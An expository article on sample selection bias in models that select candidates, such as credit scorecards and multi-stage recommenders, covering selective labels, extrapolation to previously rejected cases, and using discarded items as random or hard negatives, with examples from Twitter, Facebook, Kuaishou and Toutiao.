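# Adding rejected cases to the training data of selection models

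## How a selection model ends up training on its own choices

A selection model scores every candidate in a pool so that its operator can use the best ones and drop the rest. Banks use such models to decide on loan applications, and shops, video apps and search engines use them to choose what to show. The model learns from earlier candidates with known outcomes, such as whether a borrower repaid or a viewer watched to the end. But outcomes usually exist only for candidates that an earlier model or an official selected. A bank never finds out whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid. So the next model trains on the candidates selected in the previous round but has to score every candidate, including poor ones of kinds that were previously rejected.

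The problem is old. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) traces one family of corrections to work by the economist James Heckman in 1979, and lenders use the term "reject inference" for using rejected applicants to build a scoring model. Whether adding such cases back helps depends a good deal on how they were excluded, which is easiest to see by following a single round of selection.

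### One round of the cycle

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, write the process as a short loop. Let x stand for a candidate's recorded features and y for its outcome, 1 if good and 0 if bad. With the retraining step spelled out, a round goes like this:

1. The operator puts a model f into use.
2. A candidate arrives, with features x that the operator can see and an outcome y that nobody can see yet.
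3. The model computes a score f(x), and a rule turns the score into a decision. A threshold rule selects the candidate if f(x) reaches some value τ. A top-k rule selects the k highest scores in a batch. Write s = 1 for a selected case and s = 0 for a discarded case.
4. If s = 1, the operator uses the candidate and in time records y. If s = 0, no outcome enters the records.
5. The operator fits the next model to the pairs (x, y) with s = 1, and the new model replaces f.

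For a discarded case, y means the outcome it would have had if the operator had selected it. Step 5 produces a selected-only model. This can happen without anyone making a mistake, and because the new model makes the next round's choices, any blind spot can carry over.

The selection rule determines which properties of the score matter. A top-k rule uses only the order of the candidates. How well a model orders them is usually measured by AUC, the probability that it scores a random good case above a random bad one (0.5 is chance). A lender that accepts everyone with at least a 90% chance of repaying also needs calibration, which means that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about ninety out of a hundred applicants with a score of 90% should repay. Measuring either AUC or calibration requires outcomes, and step 4 provides them only for selected cases.

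### A lender and a recommender

Lending is the clearest example of this loop. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) reanalyses the records of a German bank that received 9,780 applications for consumer credit. The bank used a scorecard (the industry's term for a scoring model) built from 13 characteristics, and accepted 4,000 applicants, of whom 169 defaulted. It therefore has features for all 9,780 people but repayment records for only 4,000. If it builds a new scorecard from those repayment records, all the evidence about bad loans will come from 169 people who had looked good enough to get one. The other 5,780 applicants will contribute nothing, although the new scorecard will have to score many people like them. LendingClub, an American online lender, accepted a much smaller share of applications in 2014, funding 223,102 out of 1,839,397, or about one in eight.

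A recommender selects items in several stages, because a model good enough to pick the final items takes too much computation to run on a whole catalogue. Retrieval fetches thousands of items that the user might like. Pre-ranking cuts them to a few hundred with a light model. Ranking scores the remaining items with a heavier model, and re-ranking chooses what to display, taking variety and business goals into account. *RecFlow* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) provides logs from Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, which adds a coarse ranking stage after pre-ranking and a small final cut called edge ranking. The numbers of items per request are as follows.

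| Stage | Videos it receives | Videos it passes on | Largest share of those received that can reach the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | around 100 million | 8,000 | practically zero |
| Pre-ranking | 8,000 | 3,000 | 0.08% |
| Coarse ranking | 3,000 | 500 | 0.2% |
| Ranking | 500 | 120 | 1.2% |
| Re-ranking | 120 | 10 | 5% |
| Edge ranking | 10 | 6 | 60% |

The app shows one video at a time and people leave, so the logs hold about four displayed videos per request (38 million over 9.4 million requests) rather than six. The logs record watches, likes and skips only for those four. Li and colleagues point out that every stage after retrieval typically learns only from displayed items, so a pre-ranking model scores 8,000 videos and gets feedback on four. Of the 82 million videos in the logs, 89% were never shown to any of the 42,000 users the team followed. *Generative Pseudo-Labeling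 for Pre-Ranking with LLMs* (Bi, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mismatch on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform.

Newer recommenders still choose a few items from many candidates. Some now use a language model to generate the identifiers of items that a user may want next. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* that such a model most often serves as one retrieval channel, passing a hundred to more than a thousand candidates to the usual rankers. Kuaishou's OneRec is meant to replace the whole chain, but it also generates 512 candidates per request. When Kuaishou showed users the model's own top results, time spent in the app was about the same as with the old system (+0.01%). It rose by 0.54% when a separate reward model scored the candidates and chose a handful to show.

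A lender usually discards applicants who fall below a fixed bar, while a recommender discards items that lost to others in the same request and may still have been good. This difference matters when deciding whether to label all discarded cases as bad.

### What selection does to the training data

In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Lakkaraju and colleagues introduced the term "selective labels" for outcomes that the operator observes only for selected cases. In their bail example, a court learns whether a defendant fails to return to court only when the judge releases that defendant.

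Sample selection bias, the broader term, is the error that arises when a rule chose the training cases, so that they do not represent the cases the model must score. The German bank's default rate of 4.2% is an example, since it covers the people the bank judged safest and is a poor guide to the rate among all applicants. The term comes from econometrics, and Zadrozny (2004) restated the problem for machine learning in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) treat selective labels as a special case of sample selection bias in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*.

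In use, the model meets candidates from the distribution p(x, y). It trains on candidates from p(x, y | s = 1). Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(x, y | s = 1) = p(x, y) × P(s = 1 | x, y) / P(s = 1)

The last factor is the amount by which selection raises or lowers the share of each kind of case. At the German bank, P(s = 1) was 0.41. If the bank approved one kind of applicant nine times in ten, that kind would be 2.2 times as common in the training data as among applicants. A kind that it approved one time in 25 would be a tenth as common, and a kind that it never approved would be absent. For recommenders, *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) writes the same contrast as p(U, I, R | S = 1) against p(U, I, R), where U is a user, I is an item and R is the user's reaction.

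What does a selected-only model estimate, then? It estimates the chance of a good outcome among selected cases with features x. In the notation of Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, this is p₁(x) = P(y = 1 | x, s = 1), and the matching chance among discarded cases is p₀(x) = P(y = 1 | x, s = 0). The probability of selection is π(x) = P(s = 1 | x). The operator wants a blend of the two chances:

P(y = 1 | x) = π(x) p₁(x) + (1 − π(x)) p₀(x)

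We can estimate π and p₁ from the records, but not p₀. In Mansouri's example, every candidate has the same recorded features, the operator observes a quarter of the outcomes, and half of those are good. The share of good cases in the whole pool could then be anywhere from 12.5%, if every hidden outcome is bad, to 87.5%, if every hidden outcome is good. Collecting more records from the same process would not narrow that range.

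Whether p₀ differs from p₁ depends on why the operator rejected cases. Outcomes are missing at random if selection depends only on recorded features, that is, if P(s = 1 | x, y) = P(s = 1 | x). Kozodoi and colleagues note that this holds for a lender that always follows the same scorecard. When outcomes are missing at random, p₀(x) = p₁(x), so selection changes the mix of applicants but not the relation between features and repayment.

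Outcomes are missing not at random if selection also depends on something unrecorded that is related to the outcome. Suppose a loan officer overrules the scorecard because the applicant has a court judgment for debt, which the data don't record. Two applicants with the same x can then get different decisions for a reason related to repayment. D'Amour (2025) calls such factors "intangibles" in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, and worked with a microlending company whose loan officers decided every case themselves. Outcomes can also become missing not at random after the decisions are made. If a privacy rule forbids a feature that last year's scorecard used, last year's decisions depend on something that is no longer in x.

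In recommender systems, users do some of the selecting. Chen, Dong and colleagues cite a survey that compared people's ratings of randomly chosen items with the ratings they gave voluntarily. People mostly rate items they like, and they are more likely to rate items that are particularly good or bad, so whether a rating is missing depends partly on what it would have been.

It is hard to tell from the records which condition holds. By the definition above, the German bank's outcomes are missing not at random only if the bank's judgement drew on something beyond the recorded characteristics. Bücker calls them missing not at random "by construction" because the bank declined the people it judged most likely to default, but that reason alone seems insufficient. An earlier analysis of the same data estimated that the bank did draw on something more, though Bücker's own reanalysis finds that none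 of the 13 characteristics could reliably identify such an effect.

Overlap is the condition that every kind of candidate has some chance of selection (π(x) > 0 for every x). De-Arteaga and colleagues think it is rarely reasonable to assume this under selective labels, because the cases that look most clear-cut to the decision-maker are the ones that never get an outcome. In New Hampshire, for instance, a person arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so no amount of court data would show how such people behave on bail. LendingClub's 2014 records have the same gap. The lowest credit score among its funded loans was 662, and 66% of the declined applications, over a million, had lower scores. A model trained only on funded loans can only extrapolate for those applicants.

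Missing at random and overlap tend to conflict. An operator that applies a strict threshold to recorded features satisfies missing at random automatically but has no overlap, since π(x) is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. Officers who use discretion sometimes approve people the scorecard would have refused, which restores some overlap, but their reasons may not be in the file, so missing at random may fail.

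### What remains of a discarded case

Records often include the features of rejected cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues had more than 800 variables for each referral to the child-maltreatment hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whether or not a call worker had passed it on for investigation. They could not know whether investigating the other referrals would have led to the child's removal from home within 730 days. Lenders often keep less information about the applicants they reject. Bücker could compare only six characteristics across funded and declined applications at LendingClub.

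Recommenders leave far more rejected candidates unsaved, because every request produces thousands of them. For the two stages after retrieval, Li and colleagues saved 10 filtered videos per request at first and 40 later, since keeping all of them would have taken too much storage. In *From Waste to Discovery*, Fan, Meng and colleagues (2026) save only the 200 highest-scoring unshown items from each Taobao session, so that they can offer them again later. That log would have an obvious gap as training data, because it contains hardly any of the poor candidates that a model trained only on selected items has never seen.

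In most settings, a rejected case never has an outcome to record. A declined loan, for example, is never repaid or defaulted on. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) deals with an exception, automated trading on decentralised crypto exchanges, where a token that the system refuses to buy continues to trade and anyone can look up its later price.

The notation for recorded labels can hide which outcomes are missing. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the recorded label as Y = ZY*, where Y* is the true outcome and Z is 1 for selected cases and 0 for discarded ones. Every discarded case therefore gets a 0, the same value as a selected case with outcome 0. If 0 means bad, anyone who loads such a table without the selection column labels every discarded case as bad, perhaps without noticing.

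An operator that has kept a record of a rejected case can handle its missing outcome in five ways. It can assume a label, for instance by drawing random candidates from the whole pool and marking them bad without checking (random negatives). It can predict the label with a model and train on the prediction as if it were an observed outcome (a pseudo-label). It can get a label from another source, such as an expert's judgement. It can leave the case unlabelled and give more weight to selected cases that resemble the rejected ones. Or it can observe the outcome by accepting some cases regardless of score (an exploration sample), which costs a lender money in bad loans.

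## Why scores for unseen low-quality cases are unpredictable

When a model is trained only on selected candidates, very different scores for the kinds of candidate missing from its training data can fit that data equally well. The score the model gives them depends on technical choices that developers made for other reasons. This can happen in a model with only two features.

### A score that the training data leave open

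Suppose a news app predicts whether a reader will open an article. Its model uses two features: r is the article's relevance to the reader's interests, from 0 to 1, and m is 1 if the article is in the reader's language and 0 if it isn't. The model is a logistic regression, which adds up the weighted features and turns the total into a probability:

P(y = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w_r r + w_m m

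The app has only shown readers articles in their own language, so m = 1 in every training case and z is always (b + w_m) + w_r r. Relevance varies from article to article, so training can find w_r. It can also find the sum b + w_m, but it can't determine b and w_m separately. Suppose the fit gives w_r = 5 and b + w_m = −3, and then a highly relevant article (r = 0.9) arrives in a language the reader doesn't know. For this article m = 0, so z = b + 4.5, which depends on b instead of the sum.

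| w_m | b | Score if the article is in the reader's language | Score if it is in another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 4 | −7 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| −1.5 | −1.5 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

All of these models make identical predictions for every article in the log. The app would need w_m = 4, but the log contains no evidence for that value.

Plain gradient descent produces w_m = −1.5 if b and w_m both start at zero. Because m = 1 in every training case, the two numbers get the same adjustment at each step, so they stay equal and end at −1.5 each. The foreign article then scores higher than the same article in the reader's own language. A small penalty on large weights, which developers often apply to w_m but not to b, leads to w_m = 0 instead. The foreign article's score therefore depends on the starting point and the penalty, not on the training data. Neither ten million more articles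 from the same log nor a test on held-out ones would change this, because every article in the log has m = 1.

The same thing happens with features that do vary, if they vary over too narrow a range. Take the formulas x² and 4^(x−1). Both equal 1 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2, and at x = 1.5 they give 2.25 and 2, so a few noisy measurements between 1 and 2 would hardly separate them. At x = 10, x² is 100 and 4^(x−1) is 262,144. This pair comes from Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, who also prove a limit on how well any test can do. Suppose two candidate formulas differ by ε (as a root mean square) within the training range, and an analyst has n observations with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Whatever test the analyst uses, for at least one of the two formulas it gives the right answer with probability no higher than

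Φ(√n ε / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ε is a hundredth of σ, the limit is 52% with 100 observations and 69% with 10,000. If ε is zero, it stays at 50% however much data there is. The news app is in that position. Its outcomes are yes-or-no rather than Gaussian, but the logic carries over, because the competing models assign the same probability to every possible log.

The limit also applies to cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data for testing. Observations from just outside the range are much more useful for telling the two formulas apart. Where the formulas differ by ten times as much as they do inside the range, one observation is as useful as a hundred from inside.

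### What each kind of model does outside its data

When the training data don't determine a prediction, it depends on the form of the model. For example, LendingClub's funded loans included no credit scores below 662, so a model trained on them has no data on how applicants with a score of 550 would perform.

A linear model continues the trend it finds among funded borrowers. If their odds of repayment fall by a certain proportion for every ten-point drop, logistic regression assumes that the odds keep falling at that rate down to 550. Kozodoi and colleagues prefer logistic regression for guessing the outcomes of rejected applicants partly because it can extrapolate in this way. That seems better than having no trend at all, but the slope may not stay the same. The slope is also estimated from a fairly narrow band of borrowers, and those at the bottom of the band may have had other things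 in their favour.

A decision tree splits the training cases into groups, called leaves, and gives each new case the average outcome of its leaf, so it doesn't extend trends beyond the training data. The 550 applicant lands in the same leaf as someone with 662 and an otherwise identical file, so both get the same predicted risk. A tree wouldn't solve the news app's problem either, because it can't split on a feature that never varies in the training data. It would give the foreign-language article the same score as if the article were in the reader's language.

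*Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) includes an experiment that shows the ceiling on a tree's predictions. The data follow y = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃ plus a little noise, and the training inputs all lie between 0 and 1, so no training outcome is much above 6. The hardest test uses inputs between 1.3 and 2, where the true value is at least 7.8, which is higher than an ordinary tree of this type can predict. Adding a Gaussian process, a method that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, reduced the error considerably, and the estimated uncertainty grew with distance from the training data.

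Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared more kinds of model in *TabularMath*. They turned 114 maths problems into tables, sorted each table by its answers, trained on the lowest 80% of rows and tested on the top 20%. The results below are for the 100 tables built from school-level problems, which had about a hundred training rows each. They are given as R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average test answer, and negative for anything worse.

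| Model | Median R² on answers above the training range |
|---|---|
| Ordinary linear regression | −0.76 |
| Quadratic regression | 0.94 |
| Four tree ensembles | −3.35 to −5.22 |
| TabM, a neural network | −1.18 |
| TabPFN v2.5, a neural network pretrained to predict from small tables | 0.76 |
| Always predicting the largest training answer | −1.67 |

The tree ensembles did worse than a constant prediction. Quadratic regression did well because many of the problems involve multiplying two quantities, which it can represent. Increasing TabPFN's in-range training data from 128 rows to 2,048 raised its share of exactly correct answers by 22.5 percentage points on ordinary test rows but only 0.4 points on out-of-range rows.

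This may not carry over directly to lending, because the tables have no noise and in most test rows only the answer was out of range, while the main inputs stayed within it. A repayment probability also can't exceed 1, so the limit that matters is the lowest score a model can give. A tree model's lowest score comes from the worst groups of accepted borrowers, and rejected applicants may be much worse than that.

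Neural networks that fit the same data similarly well can make very different predictions outside its range. In *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering*, Kumar (2025) trained three networks on 20 simulated readings of how far a building had sunk in its first two years. The networks differed only in their activation function, the curve that each unit applies to its input. All three fitted the readings with a typical error of 2 to 3 mm. In the simulation, the building had sunk 99.3 mm by year ten. The network with ReLU units, whose curve rises in a straight line, predicted about 290 mm, while the networks with tanh and sigmoid units, whose curves flatten out, predicted about 60 mm.

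Layer normalisation, a step that rescales the values inside a network, also affects scores for unfamiliar cases. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, found that a standard ReLU network continues the local trend at the edge of its data, while adding a single layer normalisation makes the output level off. They proved that the output stays bounded for infinitely wide networks and saw the same behaviour in small ones. This is useful for a robot arm, one of their examples, but less useful for a selection model, because a score that levels off at 0.8 still gets the candidate selected. The network returns a score whether its output keeps growing or levels off. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) attributes confident, badly wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs to networks indefinitely extending whatever happened at the edge of their data.

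Kang, Setlur and colleagues found a more regular pattern for images and text in an earlier study, *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023). In tests on eight datasets, as inputs became less familiar, the networks' predictions often drifted towards the best single answer one could give without seeing the input. For a classifier, that answer is the mix of labels in the training data. Unfamiliar inputs tended to produce weaker signals in the later layers, so the constants in the network largely determined the output. There were exceptions, such as adversarial inputs.

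This fallback would be optimistic for a model trained only on selected cases, because the average training case is a selected one. For many other uses it is cautious, as Kang and colleagues describe it. At the German bank, a network that fell back on the 4.2% default rate would treat a very unusual applicant as a typical accepted customer, even if the bank had always rejected such people. The experiments used images and text, so we can only guess how far the pattern holds for tables of loan data.

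These differences can help flag unfamiliar cases. *Pre-Training Estimators for Structural Models* (2025) recommends training a tree model and a neural network on the same data and warning the user when their predictions differ substantially, because the two should roughly agree on familiar cases and tend to diverge on unfamiliar ones. The absence of a warning is less informative than a warning. In the news app, for example, a tree and a network that both happened to ignore language would both give the foreign article 0.82.

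### Twitter's retrieval model

Twitter ran into the language problem in practice. *Lessons Learned Addressing Dataset Bias in Model-Based Candidate Generation at Twitter* (Virani, Baxter and colleagues, 2020) describes a model built to fetch Tweets for the home timeline. One network turns the user and the situation into a list of numbers, another does the same for each Tweet, and the system retrieves the Tweets whose numbers lie closest to the user's. The first version trained only on Tweets Twitter had already shown to people. Tweets the user engaged with, for instance by marking them as favourites, counted as good and the rest as bad.

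The model looked good on held-out Tweets of the same kind, with an AUC of 0.89 over all users together and 0.68 within each user's own Tweets. The first figure is usually higher because a model can raise it just by recognising which users engage a lot. But when the team had the model search a sample of Tweets for each user, the top result for 76% of users was in a different language from their own. The paper's text and results table disagree on which AUC figure is which, and the table prints the 76% as "0.76%".

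Some mismatches aren't mistakes, because many people read more than one language and some have set their language wrongly. A version that used random Tweets as its bad examples still had a mismatch for 34% of users, so 34% is a fairer baseline than zero. Even so, Virani and colleagues judged the first version too poor to try on live users.

A model with an AUC of 0.89 can do this because the Tweets in its training data had all come through earlier selection systems, which rarely picked terrible ones. As with the news app, training on this data did little to lower the model's scores for Tweets in a foreign language. Retrieval makes the problem worse because it takes the highest scores from an enormous pool. If a pool contained 100 million unsuitable items and only one in 100,000 got a very high score by mistake, that would still be 1,000 items. Twitter's live experiments retrieved 200 Tweets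 per request, so these errors could fill the whole list even if the model scored nearly everything else in the pool correctly.

Virani and colleagues agree that Twitter could easily add a rule to block Tweets in the wrong language. They use language as a convenient sign of a broader fault, because a model that ignores language probably also ignores other things that make a Tweet plainly unsuitable, and nobody has written rules for all of those.

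They also reproduced the effect in a simulation with MovieLens, a public dataset of film ratings:

1. They counted every rating as a good match between a user and a film, and randomly chosen user-film pairs as bad matches.
2. They trained a model on all of these pairs and used it to score each one.
3. They kept only the pairs that scored above a threshold τ, which plays the part of an earlier selection model.
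4. They trained a new model on the pairs that remained. They tested it both on pairs that had passed the same threshold and on the full test set.

As τ rose, the new model did better on the filtered test pairs but worse on the full test set. An operator who looked only at selected cases would have concluded that stricter selection was producing better models.

The simulation has two limitations. A higher threshold also leaves fewer pairs to train on, and the team doesn't report a run that dropped the same number at random, so part of the decline could come from the smaller sample. The filtered test set also changes with τ, so the points on the rising curve come from different tests. But the gap between the two curves is what one would expect from the argument so far, and Twitter's own threshold is far stricter than any in the simulation.

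### Models that agree only on what users saw

The divergence is directly visible in pre-ranking, where two models predict the same outcome. In *On Ranking Consistency of Pre-ranking Stage*, Gu and Sheng (2022) studied the advertising system of a large Chinese shopping platform, whose light pre-ranking model and heavy ranking model both predict clicks and were both trained on displayed ads. To get the heavy model's scores for every candidate, Gu and Sheng sent copies of the requests to a separate simulator.

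The two models' predicted click rates had similar distributions on displayed ads but quite different ones on the full candidate set, most of which users never saw. To measure the disagreement, Gu and Sheng sorted ads into 50 bands by the light model's score and compared the two models' average predictions in each band. The average gap, weighted by the number of ads in each band, was 0.307, which is very large for a click probability.

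The lighter design explains only part of the gap. The gap fell to 0.032 when a model with the same features and architecture was trained on the heavy model's scores for ads that had reached the ranking stage, whether or not users saw them.

When the heavy and light models score an unseen ad differently, at least one of them is wrong, and possibly both are. Gu and Sheng use the heavy model's score as the standard, since there are no clicks on an ad that nobody saw. But the heavy model was also trained on displayed ads, so its scores for unseen ads are extrapolations too.

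The disagreement affects what users see, whichever is closer to the truth. The pre-ranking stage passed on only 64% of the ads that the ranking stage would have chosen from the full candidate set. Using the heavy click model for pre-ranking, with everything else unchanged, raised that to 96%. Errors in the other direction waste computation, because the heavy model has to score low-quality items that pre-ranking should have removed. *Both Supply and Precision* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem on the Chinese social network Weibo, where some low-quality items get high pre-ranking scores and go through to the next stage. It presents the problem as a known one and doesn't measure how often it happens.

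### When the problem is mild

The problem shrinks as the operator accepts more candidates, since fewer kinds of candidate are then missing from the data. Kozodoi and colleagues simulated a lender that repeatedly retrained its model on the loans it had approved. Missing outcomes did less damage as the acceptance rate rose, and their correction method helped only when the lender accepted fewer than 20% of applicants. That cut-off is specific to a simulated population in which 30% of applicants were good. If more applicants were good, they expect the damage would fall more slowly as the acceptance rate rose. LendingClub accepts about one in eight applicants, which is below the cut-off, and recommenders accept a much smaller share of candidates.

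Having few features also helps, because a new applicant is more likely to fall within the training range on all of them. Suppose the applicant has a 99% chance of being within range on each feature, and the features are independent. With the German bank's 13 characteristics, the applicant would be within range on all of them 88% of the time. With the 2,409 features that Kozodoi and colleagues had for a lender in Spain, this would practically never happen. Real features are correlated, so the calculation exaggerates the effect, but the direction is right. Kumar makes a related point about soil data, where a site can have ordinary values on every measurement but a combination of values that is absent from the training data. When Kozodoi and colleagues repeated their tests on smaller subsets of the 2,409 features, their corrections still helped, but by less. This is indirect evidence, because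 the tests measured the gain from the corrections and not the original damage.

A correct model form can remove the problem almost entirely. If outcomes are missing at random, a logistic regression of the right form estimates the right weights from selected cases alone, and Kozodoi and colleagues note that it needs no correction. Aguilar and colleagues show how much the form can matter by training the same neural network on one full cycle of a sine wave, once with x as its input and once with sin x and cos x. Both versions had an error of 0.3% inside the training range, but over the next cycle the error was 156% with x and still 0.3% with sin x and cos x.

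Flexible models lose this protection because they don't assume a fixed functional form. In the lending simulation, the lender used boosted trees (many small trees added together) and decided on recorded features alone, so outcomes were missing at random. One feature had no values between −3 and 1 among accepted applicants, although its distribution in the whole population peaked in that range. The model trained only on accepted applicants gave more optimistic scores than a model trained on everyone's outcomes. On average, the share of bad loans among the applicants it would accept was about six percentage points higher.

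A model with the correct form also needs its features to vary among the selected cases, or training can't find their weights. The news app's model has the right form and only two features, and its outcomes are missing at random because the app selects on language, which it records. The model still can't score an article in another language, because all the articles the app has shown are in the same one. The app would need to show readers at least a few articles in the other language to find the weight for language.

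## Labelling discarded cases as negatives

Another remedy for the news app is to take articles it never showed, label them as unopened and add them to the training data. This avoids having to show readers articles in the wrong language. Some training cases then have m = 0, and nearly all of these have the label "bad", so training raises w_m until foreign articles get low scores.

Developers of recommenders call cases labelled bad "negatives" and cases labelled good "positives". They can draw random negatives from the whole catalogue or only from the discarded items. The two methods are almost the same for a system that shows a handful of items out of millions. A lender that accepts 41% of applicants has to draw its negatives only from rejected applicants, because otherwise many negatives would be customers who repaid.

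### How many of the labels are wrong

The share of false labels equals the share of discarded cases that would have turned out well. When an operator labels 1,000 discarded cases as negatives, 50 of the labels are false if 5% of the cases would have turned out well, and 400 are false if 40% would have.

As given earlier, the chance of a good outcome is π(x) p₁(x) + (1 − π(x)) p₀(x). Labelling every discarded case as bad sets p₀ to zero, so a model trained on all the cases estimates π(x) p₁(x). This is close to the true chance if discarded cases are almost never good. Otherwise, the model's score depends heavily on how often the operator selected that kind of candidate in the past.

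Suppose a lender approved 90% of applicants with long credit histories and 10% of those with short ones, and that 80% of the first group and 90% of the second would repay, whether or not the lender approved them. If every rejected applicant were labelled as failing to repay, the model would learn repayment rates of 72% for long histories and 9% for short ones. The group that repays more often would get a much lower score because the labels would reflect the lender's past approval decisions as well as repayment.

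Lenders are probably in this position. At the German bank, 4.2% of accepted applicants defaulted. Even if rejected applicants defaulted at five times that rate, labelling them all as bad would mislabel the 79% who would repay. This method came last in a comparison on loan data.

Assuming that discarded cases are negatives is usually much safer in recommendation, because almost all Tweets would be of no interest to a given user. *Evidence Before Sampling* (Rajpal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a set of logs from Microsoft News, users clicked on only 4.13% of the articles they were shown, even though a system had already picked those articles for them. But the paper also used a dataset from Kuaishou in which 1,411 users saw nearly all of 3,327 videos, and 34.5% of the outcomes were positive. Labelling a randomly chosen video there as bad would produce a false negative (a good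 case with a bad label) about a third of the time. An operator can't tell from its own logs which of these situations it is in.

### Twitter's three models

Twitter's first retrieval model was trained only on Tweets that people had seen. Virani and colleagues trained a second model with the same positives but randomly drawn Tweets as negatives. They made a third model by training the second a little further (fine-tuning it) on the Tweets people had seen.

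| Training data | AUC on shown Tweets, all users together | AUC on shown Tweets, within each user | Users whose top Tweet was in another language | Change in favourites | Change in retweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shown Tweets only | 0.89 | 0.68 | 76% | not tested live | not tested live |
| Random negatives | 0.54 | 0.55 | 34% | −5.5% | −12.5% |
| Random negatives, then fine-tuning on shown Tweets | 0.88 | 0.67 | 46% | +3.6% | +2.4% |

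The last two columns compare each model with Twitter's existing system, which gathered Tweets using hand-written rules. They count only the timeline slots reserved for recommended Tweets.

Random negatives more than halved the wrong-language rate, but the second model was close to useless at telling which of the shown Tweets a user would like. Virani and colleagues attribute this to the task being too easy, since a model can separate a Tweet someone marked as a favourite from a random one using only broad features such as language, region and field of interest. It can then fill its list of 200 Tweets with ones on the right subject that the user would scroll past. A heavier model then ranks those 200, but it can't recover good Tweets that were left off the list.

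Fine-tuning restored almost all of the lost AUC and made the system better than the one Twitter already had, but it also worsened the language results. Virani and colleagues describe the third model's results as nearly equal to the second's, though 46% is about a third more users than 34%. They considered 46% low enough for live use, and the rise in favourites suggests they were right.

### Why the order of training matters

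The news app's model shows why the random negatives came first. Suppose training with random negatives gives b = −7 and w_m = 5, with w_r = 5 as before. The app then fine-tunes on the articles it has shown, for which b + w_m should be −3 instead of −2. As before, training on shown articles changes b and w_m equally, so they end at −7.5 and 4.5. The highly relevant foreign article now scores 0.05, and the same article in the reader's language scores 0.82. Fine-tuning corrected the sum without undoing what the model had learned about language from the random negatives.

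If the order were reversed, the random negatives would come last. They vary in every feature, so training on them to convergence would determine all three weights, and the first stage would have no effect on the final model.

In a neural network, the same weights serve many purposes, so training on shown Tweets can gradually damage what the network learned about language, even though those Tweets contain no evidence against it. Virani and colleagues limited this "catastrophic forgetting" by using a tenth of the original learning rate (the size of each adjustment) and going through the shown Tweets only once. The forgetting that remained probably caused the rise from 34% to 46%. They didn't report a run in the opposite order.

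Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2020) tried both orders in *Embedding-based Retrieval in Facebook Search* and got a different result. Moving from difficult negatives to random ones improved Facebook's search model, while moving from random to difficult ones didn't. This may not conflict with Twitter's result, because in both cases the last stage of training resembled what the company was measuring. Facebook scored its models by searching the entire index, where most documents are easy to rule out, so it makes sense to finish on data that look like the index. Twitter fine-tuned to raise engagement with the few Tweets that reach the timeline.

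### Easy and hard negatives

An easy negative is obviously unsuitable, and most random negatives are easy. A hard negative resembles a positive. For example, it might be a different person with the same name as the one a user is searching for.

Items that users saw and didn't click can be worse negatives than random documents, even though they have real outcomes. Huang and colleagues compared the two in Facebook's people search. They measured recall, the share of the results users wanted that appeared among the model's top results, over 10,000 search sessions. Recall was 55 percentage points lower for the model trained on unclicked results than for the one trained on random documents. Everything Facebook had shown matched the query in some way, while most of the index doesn't match at all, so the model trained on unclicked results failed for the same reason as Twitter's.

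When the model was trained only on random negatives, its top results for a name search were usually people with that name, but it didn't always put the right one first, even though it had information about the searcher's social connections. Random people rarely share a name, so the model could do well in training by matching names and ignoring everything else. Huang and colleagues added hard negatives by picking the documents most similar to the query from those that other searchers in the same training batch had clicked. Recall rose by 8.38% in people search, 7% in group search and 5.33% in event search.

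Adding more than two of these hard negatives per positive made the model worse. When the team searched the whole index for hard negatives, documents at ranks 101 to 500 worked better than the hardest ones. Results kept improving as the team added random negatives, up to about 100 for each hard one. A model trained only on hard negatives relied more on social and location features and got worse at matching text.

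An unclicked item isn't always a disliked one. On Taobao's homepage, many people are on their way to search for something and never look at the recommendations. Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *USD*, kept only users who had visited the relevant marketing page that day by any route, reasoning that a missing click from them was more likely to show dislike. They also gave more weight to some of the remaining cases. In a live test, clicks per user rose by 35.4% and 14.5% in two parts of the homepage, but the test doesn't separate the effect of the filter from that of the weighting.

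The most complete comparison comes from Toutiao, a Chinese news app. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Candidates are Created Equal*, trained the same kind of pre-ranking model on each of four types of negative and tested every model on all four. The figures are AUCs, with clicked items as the positives.

| Negatives used in training | Tested on shown but unclicked | Tested on items the ranking stage placed low | Tested on items the pre-ranking stage placed low | Tested on random items |
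|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items | 0.593 | 0.686 | 0.772 | 0.999 |
| Placed low by pre-ranking | 0.619 | 0.773 | 0.962 | 0.941 |
| Placed low by ranking | 0.624 | 0.902 | 0.860 | 0.886 |
| Shown but unclicked | 0.759 | 0.682 | 0.712 | 0.782 |
| All four types mixed | 0.723 | 0.863 | 0.917 | 0.983 |

The model trained on a given type of negative did best when tested on that type. The model trained on a mix did slightly worse on each type but had no serious weakness on any. Only the first test column uses real reactions from users. In the others, the negatives are items that nobody saw and the positives are all items that Toutiao chose to show, so a model can get a high AUC by learning what Toutiao tends to show, whether or not users would like it.

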